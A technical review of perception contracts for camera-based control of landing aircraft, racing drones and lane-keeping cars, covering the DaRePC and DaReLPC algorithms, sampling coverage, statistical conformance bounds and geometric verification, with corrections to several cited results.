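Li and colleagues varied the ambient light intensity from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the sun's angle relative to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 rad (−6° to 34°). The nominal condition is an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of 0. They also analyzed fog and rain but left the results out for lack of space.

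The starting set spanned only 10 m along the approach, 10 m across and 4 m in altitude, with yaw and pitch within 0.06° of their reference values. Another system would have to bring the aircraft into this set. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC returned a correct contract and a range of conditions.

That range has an irregular shape. DaRePC removed much of the region with light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed an area close to the nominal brightness, with light from 0.95 to 1.1 and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 rad (14° to 23°), because glare there makes the runway so bright that the network can't find the key points. At the same sun angles but with light of only 0.4 to 0.6, landing is safe, since the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. A rule such as "land only when the light is above 0.6" would forbid these safe landings and permit some of those with glare.

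All 30 simulated landings in the permitted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the discarded conditions violated it. The difference is too large to be a coincidence, but the samples are small. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The two safe runs in the discarded conditions also show that DaRePC removes some conditions in which the aircraft can land safely.

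Li and colleagues then enlarged the starting set to span 30 m along the approach and altitudes from 100 to 140 m. This time DaRePC found a counterexample consisting of a smaller set of starting states and a range of conditions around the nominal one. All 30 simulated runs from it violated the requirement. Reaching it took eight removals of conditions but only five splits of the starting set, although the algorithm always does both together. The other three splits probably divided pieces that don't contain the counterexample.

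The enlarged set contains the original one, for which DaRePC had already found a correct contract, so most of it may be safe. But the algorithm stops at the first counterexample and returns no contract. To find out which starting states are safe, engineers would have to remove the part that produced the counterexample and run DaRePC again. A version that set that part aside and continued would show which starting states are safe, as well as which operating conditions are.

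### Racing a drone through fog

The second case study has twice as many state variables as the first. A small quadrotor flies through a series of gates in a laboratory and has to stay inside a pipe-shaped region around its planned path. Its state consists of position, orientation, and the rates at which both change. An onboard sensor measures roll and pitch directly, so the camera system has to estimate only position and yaw.

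The images come from a neural radiance field, a model trained on photographs of the room to render it from any viewpoint. Li and colleagues varied the fog from none to heavy and the light from bright to dark. The nominal condition is clear and bright, so it lies in a corner of this range. The starting set is only 0.02 units wide in each position coordinate, and the drone starts at rest.

DaRePC needed 23 rounds even with a target conformance rate of only 70 percent. The final region was roughly a ball around the nominal condition, without the gaps and islands seen in the landing study.

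| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Operating conditions | ambient light, sun angle | fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance rate | 90% | 70% |
| Unsafe runs in permitted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The drone's boundary separates safe from unsafe flights even better than the aircraft's, although the drone's contract is weaker. This may be because fog and darkness degrade the drone's perception so severely that even a rough method finds roughly where flights begin to fail, so the result doesn't necessarily show that 70 percent conformance is enough. The 20 safe flights also started from nearly the same state, so they tested different conditions much more than different starting positions.

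### Stability in place of a safe set

DaRePC proves that a vehicle stays within bounds, but not that it gets closer to its intended path. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replaced the required boxes with a stability condition. They choose a target set around the intended path and a Lyapunov function V that is at most c inside the target set and above c outside it. Conformance keeps its usual meaning, but correctness now requires V to decrease whenever the vehicle is outside the target set, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

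In a one-dimensional version, x is the distance from the path, the controller steers back at a rate equal to the estimated distance, and the estimate is wrong by an error e. Then

V = ½x², and the rate of change of V is −x · (x + e)

If the error is at most r in either direction, V falls wherever the vehicle is more than r from the path. When the vehicle is closer than that, an error can push it outward. If the target set reaches 3.6 m to either side, the contract is correct as long as r is below 3.6 m at the edge, and r may be larger further out. The condition does not apply at the center, where the requirement that V never rise caused serious problems in the lane-keeping study.

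For the aircraft, V also depends on the orientation, and six variables are too many to check by hand. A routine called CheckLyap divides the region of interest into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool developed for verifying neural networks, to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell. CROWN bounds each nonlinear function above and below by linear functions and combines these into a bound for the whole expression. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, the contract is correct.

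The grid has to be fine because bounds over large cells are loose. In the one-dimensional version with r = 2 m, bounding x² and x · e separately over the cell from x = 3.6 to x = 8 m gives an upper bound of −12.96 + 16 = 3.04, which is inconclusive because it is positive. The true maximum is −5.76, so V falls throughout the cell. For a cell from 4 to 4.5 m, the same calculation gives −7, which is enough to prove that V falls. CROWN's linear bounds are usually tighter, but they also improve with smaller cells. In six dimensions, ten intervals per variable make a million cells.

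The algorithm built on this check, DaReLPC, has a simpler loop than DaRePC. If the check fails, DaReLPC removes some operating conditions, refits the contract and checks the entire region again, so it doesn't rely on sets cleared with an outdated contract. It never divides the starting states or returns a counterexample. If the aircraft is unstable even in nominal conditions, the loop runs forever, so the completeness result assumes that the aircraft is stable in those conditions.

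The aircraft follows the same 3° approach as in 2023, but the camera now has to provide only the aircraft's position, because gyroscopes measure its orientation. The target set is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error within 3.6 m, since ½ · 3.6² = 6.48. The yaw error ψ adds 5 · (1 − cos ψ) to V, so an aircraft exactly on the path could have a yaw error of up to 107° and still be in the target set. Safe touchdown therefore needs a separate condition on orientation.

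Stability also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will reach the target set before it lands. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target set. An aircraft that starts 5 m to the side has V = 12.5 and could take 6,020 seconds, or 100 minutes, to reach the target set at that rate. The approach lasts less than 4 minutes, and V is guaranteed to fall by only 0.23 in that time. The aircraft probably converges much faster, and CROWN's bounds could show how much faster. The bound closest to zero gives a guaranteed rate for the whole region, and engineers could use that rate to calculate a deadline.

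Two steps in the proof need repair. The general theorem that the 2025 paper uses requires a minimum rate of decrease that varies continuously and is zero exactly on the target set, but the chosen rate jumps from 0 to 0.001 at the boundary. A direct argument can replace the theorem. Outside the target set, V decreases at least as fast as the chosen rate, so it reaches 6.48 in finite time, and it can't rise above 6.48 again because it can only decrease there. This argument also assumes that the aircraft never leaves the region CheckLyap has examined. A decreasing V doesn't guarantee that by itself, as the lane-keeping car with its limited range of headings showed, so the starting states have to lie in a set of the form V ≤ c that fits entirely inside the region.

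DaReLPC found a valid contract and a range of safe conditions for two sets of images, one from Gazebo and one from Google Earth. The Gazebo images cover the same light intensities and sun angles as those in the 2023 study. The Google Earth images show the approaches to Heathrow and O'Hare, with light from 0.6 to 1 and snow from 0 to 0.4. In the nominal condition, there is no snow and the lighting is unchanged. In both cases, the safe conditions again form an irregular, non-convex set. The Google Earth study uses pictures of real airports instead of a modeled runway, but it isn't a test with camera footage from landings, because the light and snow levels are adjustable parameters of the images.

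### The permitted conditions and the discarded ones

A vehicle's operational design domain is the range of conditions it is designed for. Engineers usually specify it in advance, from experience. Mitra and colleagues describe perception contracts as a way to discover it. An engineer starts with a large range, computes a contract, and shrinks the range until the contract conforms and is correct. Such a method could be useful in research on landing by camera. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on data sets for that task, finds that studies in the field rarely describe their operational design domain in detail and typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

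Engineers can also use the map of conditions to improve the system. To address the glare problem, they could change the camera exposure or add training images with a bright runway, then run the algorithm again to see whether it still excludes that region. An average accuracy over all conditions would not show where the problem was.

Using the map in flight is more difficult. The sun's angle to the runway follows from the time, the date and the airport's location, so a dispatcher could work out hours ahead when it will be unfavorable. But the light intensity of 0.6 is a simulator setting, and somebody would have to match it to a real light meter reading. Conditions also change during the approach. The safety theorem allows this as long as they stay in the permitted range, but if a cloud moves away from the sun, the aircraft could go from the safe, dim region into the one with glare. It would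 then have to go around, and the proof doesn't cover that maneuver or the flight to another airport.

No version of the algorithm distinguishes discarded conditions that are dangerous from those that merely could not be proved safe. An airline would want to know how often each kind occurs. In the nesting experiment, six rounds removed 22 percent of the samples, at an almost constant pace. If the 12 rounds of the main landing study removed conditions at the same pace, they discarded a little over two-fifths of the range. That figure would not be the share of landings lost, because the samples weight each tested combination of light and sun without regard to how often it occurs at an airport.

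Other methods keep all the operating conditions. Akinwande and colleagues call a starting state safe only if every run from it reaches the goal without touching an unsafe state, under every condition, such as lighting, that their image generator represents. If a starting state fails in one kind of weather, they exclude the starting state, whereas DaRePC would exclude the weather. Their approach is more useful for a car that has to brake in any light, but a list of permitted conditions may be better for an aircraft that can divert.

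Miao and colleagues keep fog and rain among the operating conditions and correct the estimates while the vehicle is moving. The two approaches can be combined. If a correction works in part of the discarded range, engineers could restore that part. They would have to rerun the safety check with the correction included, because it changes which action the controller takes for a given estimate.

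## How much of the state space the data must cover

Conformance concerns every state in the invariant and every permitted operating condition, but engineers can record only finitely many images. The images they need depend on how they will use the contract. Fitting a radius that holds throughout the invariant requires samples from every region of the state space. Using the contract in all permitted weather requires samples from across the operating conditions. Predicting how often the estimate will violate the contract on the road requires sampling states and conditions as often as the car encounters them.

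A data set can meet one of these demands and fail another. Suppose a lane-keeping module violates its contract in every image taken near the lane edge with the car facing outward, and in a fifth of all other images taken at dusk. These edge states make up 5 percent of a grid of states but 0.1 percent of driving time. Dusk accounts for 5 percent of driving time.

| 10,000 images from | Edge failures | Dusk failures | Measured miss rate |
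|---|---|---|---|
| a grid of states, at noon | 500 images | none | 5.0% |
| recorded drives at all hours | 10 images | 100 images | 1.1% |
| a grid of states, half at noon and half at dusk | 500 images | 950 images | 14.5% |

The noon grid misses the dusk problem. The recorded drives give the right miss rate for the road, but their ten edge images may all come from one incident, which would be too little data to fit a radius there. The mixed grid contains plenty of both failures, but its miss rate is 13 times the real one. Hsieh and colleagues, who sampled uniformly, warn against reading their conformance rates as probabilities of system safety, because nobody knows how the sampling distribution relates to real driving.

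Engineers who know how often the car visits each state in each light can weight the results from the mixed grid and recover the 1.1 percent. The weights are valid only for one controller. Dean and colleagues point out in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that a new controller built from the data changes which images the camera will see.

Covering the range of operating conditions depends more on how many different conditions are sampled than on how many images are collected. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, the region of glare near normal brightness covers 3.2 percent of the tested range of light and sun angle. Ten recording flights, each in lighting drawn at random from that range, would have a 72 percent chance of missing the region, however many images each flight produced. A 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once would take 92 flights. Unlike a real aircraft,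 a simulator can easily change the light for every image.

### Smoothness between samples

Any claim about the states between samples needs an assumption, and the usual one is smoothness. If the perception error changes by at most L when the state changes by one unit, and every state lies within η of a sample, then

error in any state ≤ error at the nearest sample + L · η

If the error is at most 10 cm at every sample, L is 20 cm per meter, and every state is within 5 cm of a sample, then the error is at most 11 cm everywhere.

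By the same inequality, a contract needs a spacing η of at most (r − m) / L, where r is the largest safe radius and m is the largest error at the samples. For the car 0.9 meters from the center, r is 0.142 if V must not rise. If meters and radians count equally and L = 0.2, η can be at most 0.21 when m = 0.10, but only 0.01 when m = 0.14. A less accurate module therefore needs much denser data, in this case 21 times denser along every dimension.

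This argument covers every state, whereas a conformance rate is an average, so the two need very different amounts of data. The 40,000 samples in the landing study were enough to estimate the average, regardless of the number of variables. But each image depends on five state variables and two operating conditions, and a regular grid of 40,000 points in seven dimensions has fewer than five values per variable, so a region of failures could easily lie between the grid points.

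Random sampling also leaves larger gaps than a regular grid. If 300 images fall at random in a cell divided into 100 equal parts, about five parts will contain no image. Each cell in Hsieh and colleagues' data covers six combinations of road type and lighting, which leaves about 50 images per combination. For any one combination, about 60 of the 100 parts will be empty.

### A safe set around the training data

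Dean and colleagues use smoothness to prove a result about the closed loop, assuming that the dynamics are linear and known, that the camera image depends only on the state, and that the perception error at the training points is at most R₀. Their smoothness constant S is less demanding than L because it only limits how much the error can differ between a state and a training point within distance r of it, not between any two states.

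The proof combines two inequalities, one about perception and one about control:

largest error ≤ R₀ + S · (largest distance from the training data)

largest distance from the training data ≤ D + Φ · (largest error)

D is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and Φ measures how strongly perception errors push it off course. Good perception keeps the vehicle close to the data, and staying close keeps perception good. The loop closes if S · Φ is below 1 and the resulting distance is at most r. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

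largest error ≤ (R₀ + S · D) / (1 − S · Φ)

For R₀ = 5 cm, D = 10 cm, S = 0.2 and Φ = 2, the error stays below 11.7 cm and the vehicle stays within 33.3 cm of the training data. The smoothness assumption therefore has to hold for distances up to r = 33.3 cm.

The published formula has D where this one has S · D. That makes it needlessly loose when S is below 1 and wrong when S is above 1. With S = 3 and Φ = 0.2, the published formula gives 37.5 cm instead of 87.5 cm. The condition for closing the loop is correct as printed. The proof also assumes that the vehicle stays within r before proving it. Induction over time steps fixes this, because the state at each step depends only on earlier errors.

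The condition is strict, and the paper shows that it has to be for one class of systems. If S · Φ can reach 1 in these systems, some error function with slope S prevents the vehicle from settling at its target.

Estimating S is harder than using it. To estimate it, Dean and colleagues place a dense set of extra samples around every training point, take the steepest slope they observe, and add a margin. Putting every state within ε of a sample takes (r/ε)^d extra samples per training point, where d is the number of dimensions. For r = 20 cm and ε = 1 cm, that is 400 samples in two dimensions and 160,000 in four. The margin depends on L, the stronger constant, which can't be determined from the samples. The guarantee therefore still requires an unknown constant, L instead of S, but a rough guess is enough if ε is small.

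The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels. The simulated vehicle was modeled as a point that could accelerate in any direction, unlike a steered car, and had to follow one repeating route. One perception module was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images from around the route. The other matched each image to a database of about 200 images with known positions. For both, the error grew with distance from the nearest training point, as the theory assumes. Controllers that satisfied the condition on Φ kept the vehicle near the training data, while two standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed.

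### When a detector loses a lane line

A lane detector can violate the assumption abruptly. When LaneNet misses a line, the software may measure the distance to the neighboring lane instead.

Suppose the estimate is wrong by 5 cm at every offset except between 0.94 and 0.96 m, where the detector confuses the lanes and the error is 4 m. Samples at 0.90 and 1.00 m show the same error, so the smoothness argument gives a bound of a few centimeters for the whole interval. Samples 1 cm apart would reveal the jump, but the steepest observed slope, L, would then be almost 400. With samples 1 mm apart, it would be almost 4,000. The largest distance from any state to its nearest sample, η, is half the spacing, or 5 mm and 0.5 mm respectively. L · η is therefore about 2 m in both cases, and sampling even more densely would not lower the bound.

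Dean and colleagues' inequalities still hold when there is a jump, because S only compares states with a training point. With a training point at 0.90 m and the jump 4 cm away, S is about 99. The controller would then have to keep Φ below about 0.01, and so practically ignore the camera. The procedure for estimating S fails when there is a jump, because its margin requires a finite L.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their image-matching module may not be smooth when matching fails, but report that no such failure seems to have occurred with their robust controller. Landing systems have the same weakness. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a pipeline that picks the runway candidate with the highest confidence, provided it exceeds a threshold, and calculates the aircraft's position from that candidate's key points. A tiny movement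 can make the estimate vanish by pushing the confidence below the threshold, or make it jump by giving another candidate the highest confidence.

One way around this would be to treat the number of detected lines as an extra output and apply the smoothness argument separately to each group of images with the same number. The controller could then reject an estimate when a line is missing. This approach wouldn't help when the detector finds the right number of lines but the wrong ones.

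### The cost of a grid, and ways to reduce it

Hsieh and colleagues' finest lane-keeping grid has 160 cells, so 300 images per cell comes to 48,000 images. A grid with six state variables and ten intervals per variable has a million cells, which would take 300 million images at the same density. A simulator that renders 30 images per second would need 116 days to produce them.

| Design | Regions | Images, at 300 per region |
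|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, 8 × 20 grid | 160 | 48,000 |
| Lane keeping, four quadrants with eight bands of V | 32 | 9,600 |
| Six variables, full grid | 1,000,000 | 300 million |
| Six variables, 64 orthants with eight bands of V | 512 | 153,600 |
| Six variables, cells near a planned path only | 2,430 | 729,000 |

Using bands of V, or sublevel sets, reduces the number of images needed only because the regions are larger. In six dimensions, 300 samples per region are equivalent to a grid with fewer than three values per variable. That is enough to estimate an average for the region, but it leaves very large gaps between samples.

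Adaptive cells, such as the smaller ones that Hsieh and colleagues propose near the lane center, are a better way to reduce the number of images. The safety requirement can also show where no data are needed. If V only has to stay below 1.27, no steering command can violate the requirement in one step from any state on the grid with an offset of up to 0.9 m. The tolerable set at those states therefore contains every estimate, and the contract conforms there without any images. Only the outermost offset interval on either side needs data, which reduces 160 cells to 40 and 48,000 images to 12,000. This only requires running the safety analysis before collecting the images.

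Sampling only near reachable states has the largest effect in high dimensions. The last row of the table assumes that the vehicle moves through all ten intervals of one variable but, at each of them, stays within three intervals of each of the other five variables. To check that the data cover enough, engineers can fit the contract, compute the reachable set with it in the loop, and see whether that set lies inside the sampled region. If it doesn't, they have to extend the region and repeat.

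Coverage matters even more when a planner uses the fitted error bound. Leeman and colleagues tested such a planner on a model racing car, with a 64-value laser scan in place of camera images. It was safe in all runs, compared with 93 percent for an earlier method. But a bound can be low because perception is good or because the data missed an error, and a planner that favors low bounds will steer toward states of both kinds.

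### Samples along a planned path

For a module that processes one image at a time, engineers can place the simulated vehicle in any state and record the estimate. This doesn't work for the racing drone, whose particle filter combines each image with earlier ones. If the drone were placed in a randomly chosen state, the filter would have no earlier images to combine. Its estimates would be less accurate than in flight if it started with widely scattered guesses, and more accurate if it started at the true position.

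Li and colleagues sampled along the reference trajectory for this reason. They note that the filter's accuracy may improve during a flight and that sharp turns in the path affect it. But the resulting contract is specific to that trajectory. If the planner moves a gate or tightens a turn, the vehicle reaches the same position with a different history, and the old data may no longer apply.

Path data also contain less information than their size suggests. The formula that gives the drone's minimum of 5,756 samples assumes the samples are independent, but successive outputs of a particle filter are dependent because a bad estimate makes the next one more likely to be bad. Counting each whole flight as one sample would be safer, as Geng and colleagues do in their conformal method.

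For the landing aircraft, whose perception module has no memory, the two designs can be used together. Uniform samples reveal weak spots anywhere in the approach region, and samples from simulated flights give the conformance rate the aircraft will experience. The higher conformance along the flights suggests that the aircraft spends most of its time in states where perception is comparatively good. The uniform samples are still worth keeping, because a gust can carry the aircraft into the other states.

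### What rare failures require

If the true violation rate is p, the probability of finding no violations in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a test with no violations shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 images without a violation show only that the rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a violation.

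A test with no failures across the whole lane-keeping grid would bound the average failure rate at 3/48,000, or one in 16,000. The module could still fail on one image in 100 in a single cell, since each cell has only 300 of the samples. Bounding the rates of all 160 cells at once with 95 percent confidence requires allowing for a lucky result in any of them, which raises the limit per cell from 1 to 2.7 percent.

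Independent samples are hard to collect outside a simulator. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, but they may all show one road in one kind of weather. For failures that depend on the weather, the number of independent samples is closer to the number of days recorded than to the number of frames.

The size of rare errors is even harder to determine than their frequency. With 300,000 clean samples, one can support a reliability of 99.999 percent, or a rate of one in 100,000. Dean and colleagues cite a requirement of billions of samples for a guarantee at that level on the conditional value at risk, the average size of the worst errors. They also warn against estimating the worst case with the bootstrap, which reuses recorded data to simulate new samples. A simulated sample cannot contain an error larger than the largest one on record.

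### Searching for failures

A search program such as VerifAI, which Ghosh and colleagues used, chooses each test based on earlier results and can find failures that random samples would almost never hit. Such a search can use the tolerable set to target states in which the estimate comes close to being unsafe. Li and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Shoouri and colleagues, who calculated the range of errors a landing system could tolerate and looked for states in which perception errors exceeded it, but didn't vary the operating conditions.

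Search also needs the error to change somewhat smoothly. If the error grows gradually toward a failure, the search can use each test result to find a worse case. But when the detector loses a lane line abruptly, nearby tests show no rise in error, and the search does little better than chance. Including the detector's internal confidence in the score could help, since the confidence may decline before the line is lost.

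Failures found by search shouldn't simply be added to the data used to fit a contract. Suppose LearnContract fits a constant radius at the 91 percent level to 10,000 random samples, and engineers add 1,000 failures whose errors all exceed those of the random samples. The fit can leave only 990 of the 11,000 samples outside, so the radius grows to include every random sample and ten of the failures. The contract is then much larger than intended and may fail the safety check. It is better to keep the failures separate and use them to decide where to place more cells or which conditions to exclude.

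The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because its tests aren't random draws from the operating conditions. Lin and colleagues' worst-case method avoids this problem, but its error bounds still have to come from data or a model of the camera.

### Geometry in place of samples

For some scenes, the image follows from the geometry, and software can calculate what the camera would see over a whole range of states.

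*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for scenes with several moving parts. The method cuts the picture into parts, such as the cart and the pole it balances, and describes how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes. It then computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel over a range of states, combines the parts into one picture, and passes the bounds through the controller and the dynamics to get an over-approximation of the next states. Bounding a 100 by 100 pixel color image takes 4.3 seconds for a pendulum and 26.2 seconds for a pair of linked arms.

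Their controllers turn images directly into actions, so there is no estimate and no perception contract. But the same pixel bounds, passed through a perception module, would give a set that provably contains every estimate from a cell of states. Conformance would then be proved rather than measured, at least for that scene. The scenes are simple, however, with flat parts that move in front of a fixed camera. From a moving car, the whole view changes at once, and nearby objects hide others. The researchers also note that using the method outside simulation would require a further guarantee that the simulated image matches the real one.

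Flat objects are easier because a simple formula, called a homography, describes how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses homographies to verify networks against camera motion in three dimensions. It reports previously unknown weaknesses in standard test networks and includes a case study of a runway classifier. Runways suit such methods because they are nearly flat and their markings follow published standards.

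*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set of camera poses (positions and orientations) that could have produced a given image. The set plays the same role as an inverse perception contract, but is derived from geometry instead of training data. In a simulated landing with images of 200 by 200 pixels, the set contained the true pose in all 100 random tests. Those tests alone would only limit the miss rate to about 3 percent, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof. Far from the runway, many poses produce nearly the same image, so the set becomes larger. More data wouldn't shrink it, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell those poses apart.

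A geometric model doesn't always remove the need for sampling. Santa Cruz and colleagues use theirs to generate images on a dense grid of poses, then use a smoothness argument to cover the poses between grid points. The grid has 1.58 million poses for a traffic sign and 5.83 million for runway markings, with steps of 50 mm and 5°. At their measured speeds, generating the images takes about an hour and a half for the sign and two days for the runway. Halving the steps in all six dimensions would multiply these times by 64, to four days and 132 days.

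For the sign, the largest position error on the grid is 375 mm, and the certified bound for all poses is 434 mm. The difference comes from the grid step and two smoothness constants, one for how fast the image changes with the pose and one for how fast the estimate changes with the image. The researchers set the first constant to 1. But their images have only black and white pixels, which jump between the two values as the camera moves, so no finite constant can bound how fast the image changes.

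The reported numbers are also inconsistent. With the constants as given, moving the camera by 1 m could change the estimate by at most 165 mm. The grid contains many pairs of poses 1 m apart, and at least one pose in each pair would then have an error of 417 mm or more, yet the largest error on the grid is 375 mm. The 500,000 poses used to check the bound came from the grid, so they don't test the states in between. One could repair the proof by calculating how many pixels can flip between a grid point and any pose near it, since the outline of the sign is known. Until then, the 434 mm figure is an extrapolation from a very dense set of measurements.

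Even a repaired proof would cover poses better than operating conditions, because Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude large obstructions and overall changes in lighting from their guarantee. The glare that blinded the landing system in Li and colleagues' study is one such lighting change, so finding that problem would still require images recorded or simulated in that light.

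## What conformance on held-out, shifted and real data shows

Even 40,000 images are a small sample of the situations a contract covers. Tests on new data can show how well the contract holds in other situations, provided that the new data did not influence the contract.

### The conformance rate and its margin of error

The conformance rate p is the probability that the estimate lies in M(x) when the state x and operating conditions e are drawn at random from a distribution D. Nobody can calculate p, because it depends on the camera and the network, so a test draws n samples and measures the share p̂ whose estimates lie in their sets M(x).

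Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far p̂ can exceed p by luck. For n independent samples and any positive t,

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right side equal to a small error probability δ and solving for t gives the margin. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use this formula.

| Case | Samples | Confidence | Margin |
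|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, one cell | 300 | 90% | 0.062 |
| Drone racing | 5,756 | 99% | 0.020 |
| Landing, calculated minimum | about 34,500 | 99.9% | 0.010 |
| Landing, number used | 40,000 | 99.9% | 0.009 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Confidence is cheaper, since going from 90 to 99.9 percent only triples the number.

If 90 percent of the images in a lane-keeping cell conform, the true rate in that cell is at least 83.8 percent, with 90 percent confidence. This bound holds for one cell picked before the test. For the bounds of all 160 cells to hold at once, δ has to be 0.1/160, which raises the margin from 0.062 to 0.111. Even a cell where every image conforms would then have a lower bound of only 88.9 percent. These bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rates near 100 percent. An exact binomial calculation would give 97.6 percent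 for the same cell.

### Samples that shaped the contract

The inequality assumes that the samples are independent tests of a map M that was fixed beforehand. If the samples were used to build M, the inequality can be completely wrong. For example, a map that only lists the estimates recorded in each state contains all 40,000 samples it was built from. The inequality would then imply a true rate above 99 percent, when the true rate is zero.

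LearnContract can't memorize its data in this way, but its conformance rate on the fitting data depends mostly on the chosen quantile level. Quantile regression at 91 percent leaves about 9 percent of the fitting samples outside the contract, however poor the perception module is, because a poorer module gets larger balls. Li and colleagues report 92.4 percent for the landing contract and don't mention separate test images for that figure. If it comes from the fitting samples, it is hardly evidence about the quality of perception. It is also higher than ordinary quantile regression at 91 percent would produce on those samples, so the software probably does something the paper leaves out.

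Reusing the data probably adds little error here. If the center is fixed in advance and only a constant radius is fitted to the data, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin that holds for all radii at once and equals Hoeffding's margin for a single radius. Fitting a center and radius with a few dozen coefficients requires a larger margin, but with 40,000 samples, overfitting should be small.

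Dropping operating conditions can distort the measured conformance rate more. Suppose a simulator has 1,000 combinations of light and sun angle, with ten test images for each, and 90 percent of estimates conform in every combination. By chance, about 349 combinations will have no misses and 387 will have one. An algorithm that keeps the 500 combinations with the fewest misses would measure a rate of 97 percent on their 5,000 images. Hoeffding's formula would then give a lower bound of 94.3 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, although the true rate is still 90 percent.

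DaRePC as written avoids this problem by drawing new samples after each removal, but Li and colleagues' convergence experiment reused a single pool of samples. In that experiment, the measured conformance rate rose from 85.9 to 89.1 percent over six rounds of removal. They conclude that refinement preserves the conformance rate, but these figures can't show that it does so for new images in the remaining conditions.

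### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to set some images aside and measure the rate on them only after finishing the contract and the list of permitted conditions. Hoeffding's formula then applies unchanged. Engineers can also use the held-out images to correct the radius. They divide each held-out residual by the fitted radius for its state and sort the ratios. With 999 images and a target of 91 percent, they take the 910th smallest ratio. If it is 1.08, they enlarge every ball by 8 percent, and a new estimate from the same distribution will then lie in its ball with at least 91 percent probability. They then have to repeat the safety check with the larger balls.

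If the check fails, engineers can refit the contract and reuse the same held-out images for a fixed number of rounds, as long as each test tells them only whether to continue. Allowing up to 13 rounds changes δ to δ/13, which increases the margin from 0.009 to 0.011 with 40,000 held-out images.

The other remedy is a uniform bound, which covers every contract the method could have chosen, so the fitting data can be reused. For K candidates listed in advance, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ). If an algorithm may keep any subset of 100 weather cells, K is 2¹⁰⁰, but with 40,000 samples in the cells it keeps, the margin is only 0.031. Flexible contracts such as Perceptor's decision trees have far more candidates, so held-out images suit them better.

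Hsieh and colleagues collected separate test images in each cell, from the same range of roads and lighting. Astorga and colleagues tested Perceptor's trees on new simulated drives. Geng and colleagues used one set of runs to choose regions and another to compute bounds. Li and colleagues got their separate data from simulated landings and drone flights that they ran after fitting the contracts.

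### Fourteen misses per landing

The 98.6 percent conformance rate in the 30 simulated landings corresponds to about 410 misses, or 14 per landing. If the misses were independent, only about one landing in a million would have none. Yet all 30 landings were safe, and only one left the computed reachable set.

The conformance rate per estimate, p, determines very little about whole runs. If a run has T estimates, the share of runs without a miss is at most p and at least 1 − T(1 − p). For p = 0.986 and T = 1,000, the lower limit is negative, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98.6 percent. p would have to be at least 99.995 percent to guarantee, from the rate alone, that 95 percent of these runs have no miss. The safety theorem covers only runs without a miss.

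Many runs with misses are safe because a miss is only an estimate outside the fitted ball. The ball's edge is not the edge of the tolerable set, and the aircraft needs time to respond. The steering rule in Li and colleagues' appendix allows a rough calculation. For small angles at 10 m/s, the sideways offset y obeys

y″ = −1.1·y′ − (y + e)

where e is the error in the estimated sideways position, in meters. Suppose the camera delivers ten estimates per second and one of them is wrong by 10 m. The aircraft drifts about half a meter and comes back. Ten such errors spread over the approach cause ten small drifts, but ten in a row push the aircraft 5 m off its path. If the error persists, the aircraft settles 10 m to the side. The conformance rate is the same for the scattered errors and the consecutive ones.

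Clustering also explains how a system with a high conformance rate can be unsafe. Suppose glare blinds the camera for the whole of one landing in 70, and every other estimate conforms. The rate is again 98.6 percent, but one landing in 70 may fail. A series of 30 test landings has a 65 percent chance of missing this problem.

Li and colleagues don't report whether the 410 or so misses were spread evenly across landings or came mostly from a few. The landing that left the reachable set must have had at least one miss. Only one of the 30 runs left the set, but the true share of landings that do so could be as high as 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The number of runs without a miss and the longest streak of misses would be more useful than the overall miss rate, and both are easy to extract from the same logs.

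### Thirty runs are thirty samples

Estimates from one landing share the same light and nearly the same path, so they aren't independent. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the conformance rates of whole landings, because the landings are independent and each rate is between 0 and 1. The effective sample size is then the number of landings.

| Test | Measured rate | Margin if all estimates were independent | Margin counting runs |
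|---|---|---|---|
| 30 landings, about 30,000 estimates | 98.6% | 0.007 | 0.223 |
| 20 drone flights | 93.6% | not reported in enough detail | 0.274 |

Both margins are for 95 percent confidence and runs of equal length. By this conservative estimate, the true rate is at least 76 percent for the landings and at least 66 percent for the drone flights.

The drone's 93.6 percent is far above the 72.4 percent reported for its fitting data. The fitting samples also came from along the planned path, so different positions can't explain much of the gap. The particle filter may become more accurate during a continuous flight, or the 20 flights could have included unusually many with easy conditions, since each has only one level of fog and light. The run-based margin is wide enough to include 72.4 percent, so the flights don't prove that the contract fits better in flight than on the fitting data.

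### Perceptor on new drives

Astorga and colleagues tested Perceptor's contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, with at least 400 pairs of true value and estimate per drive. They labeled each pair safe or unsafe and measured how often the contract agreed with the label. They call this rate precision, but most people would call it classification accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues use "precision" to mean the conformance rate.

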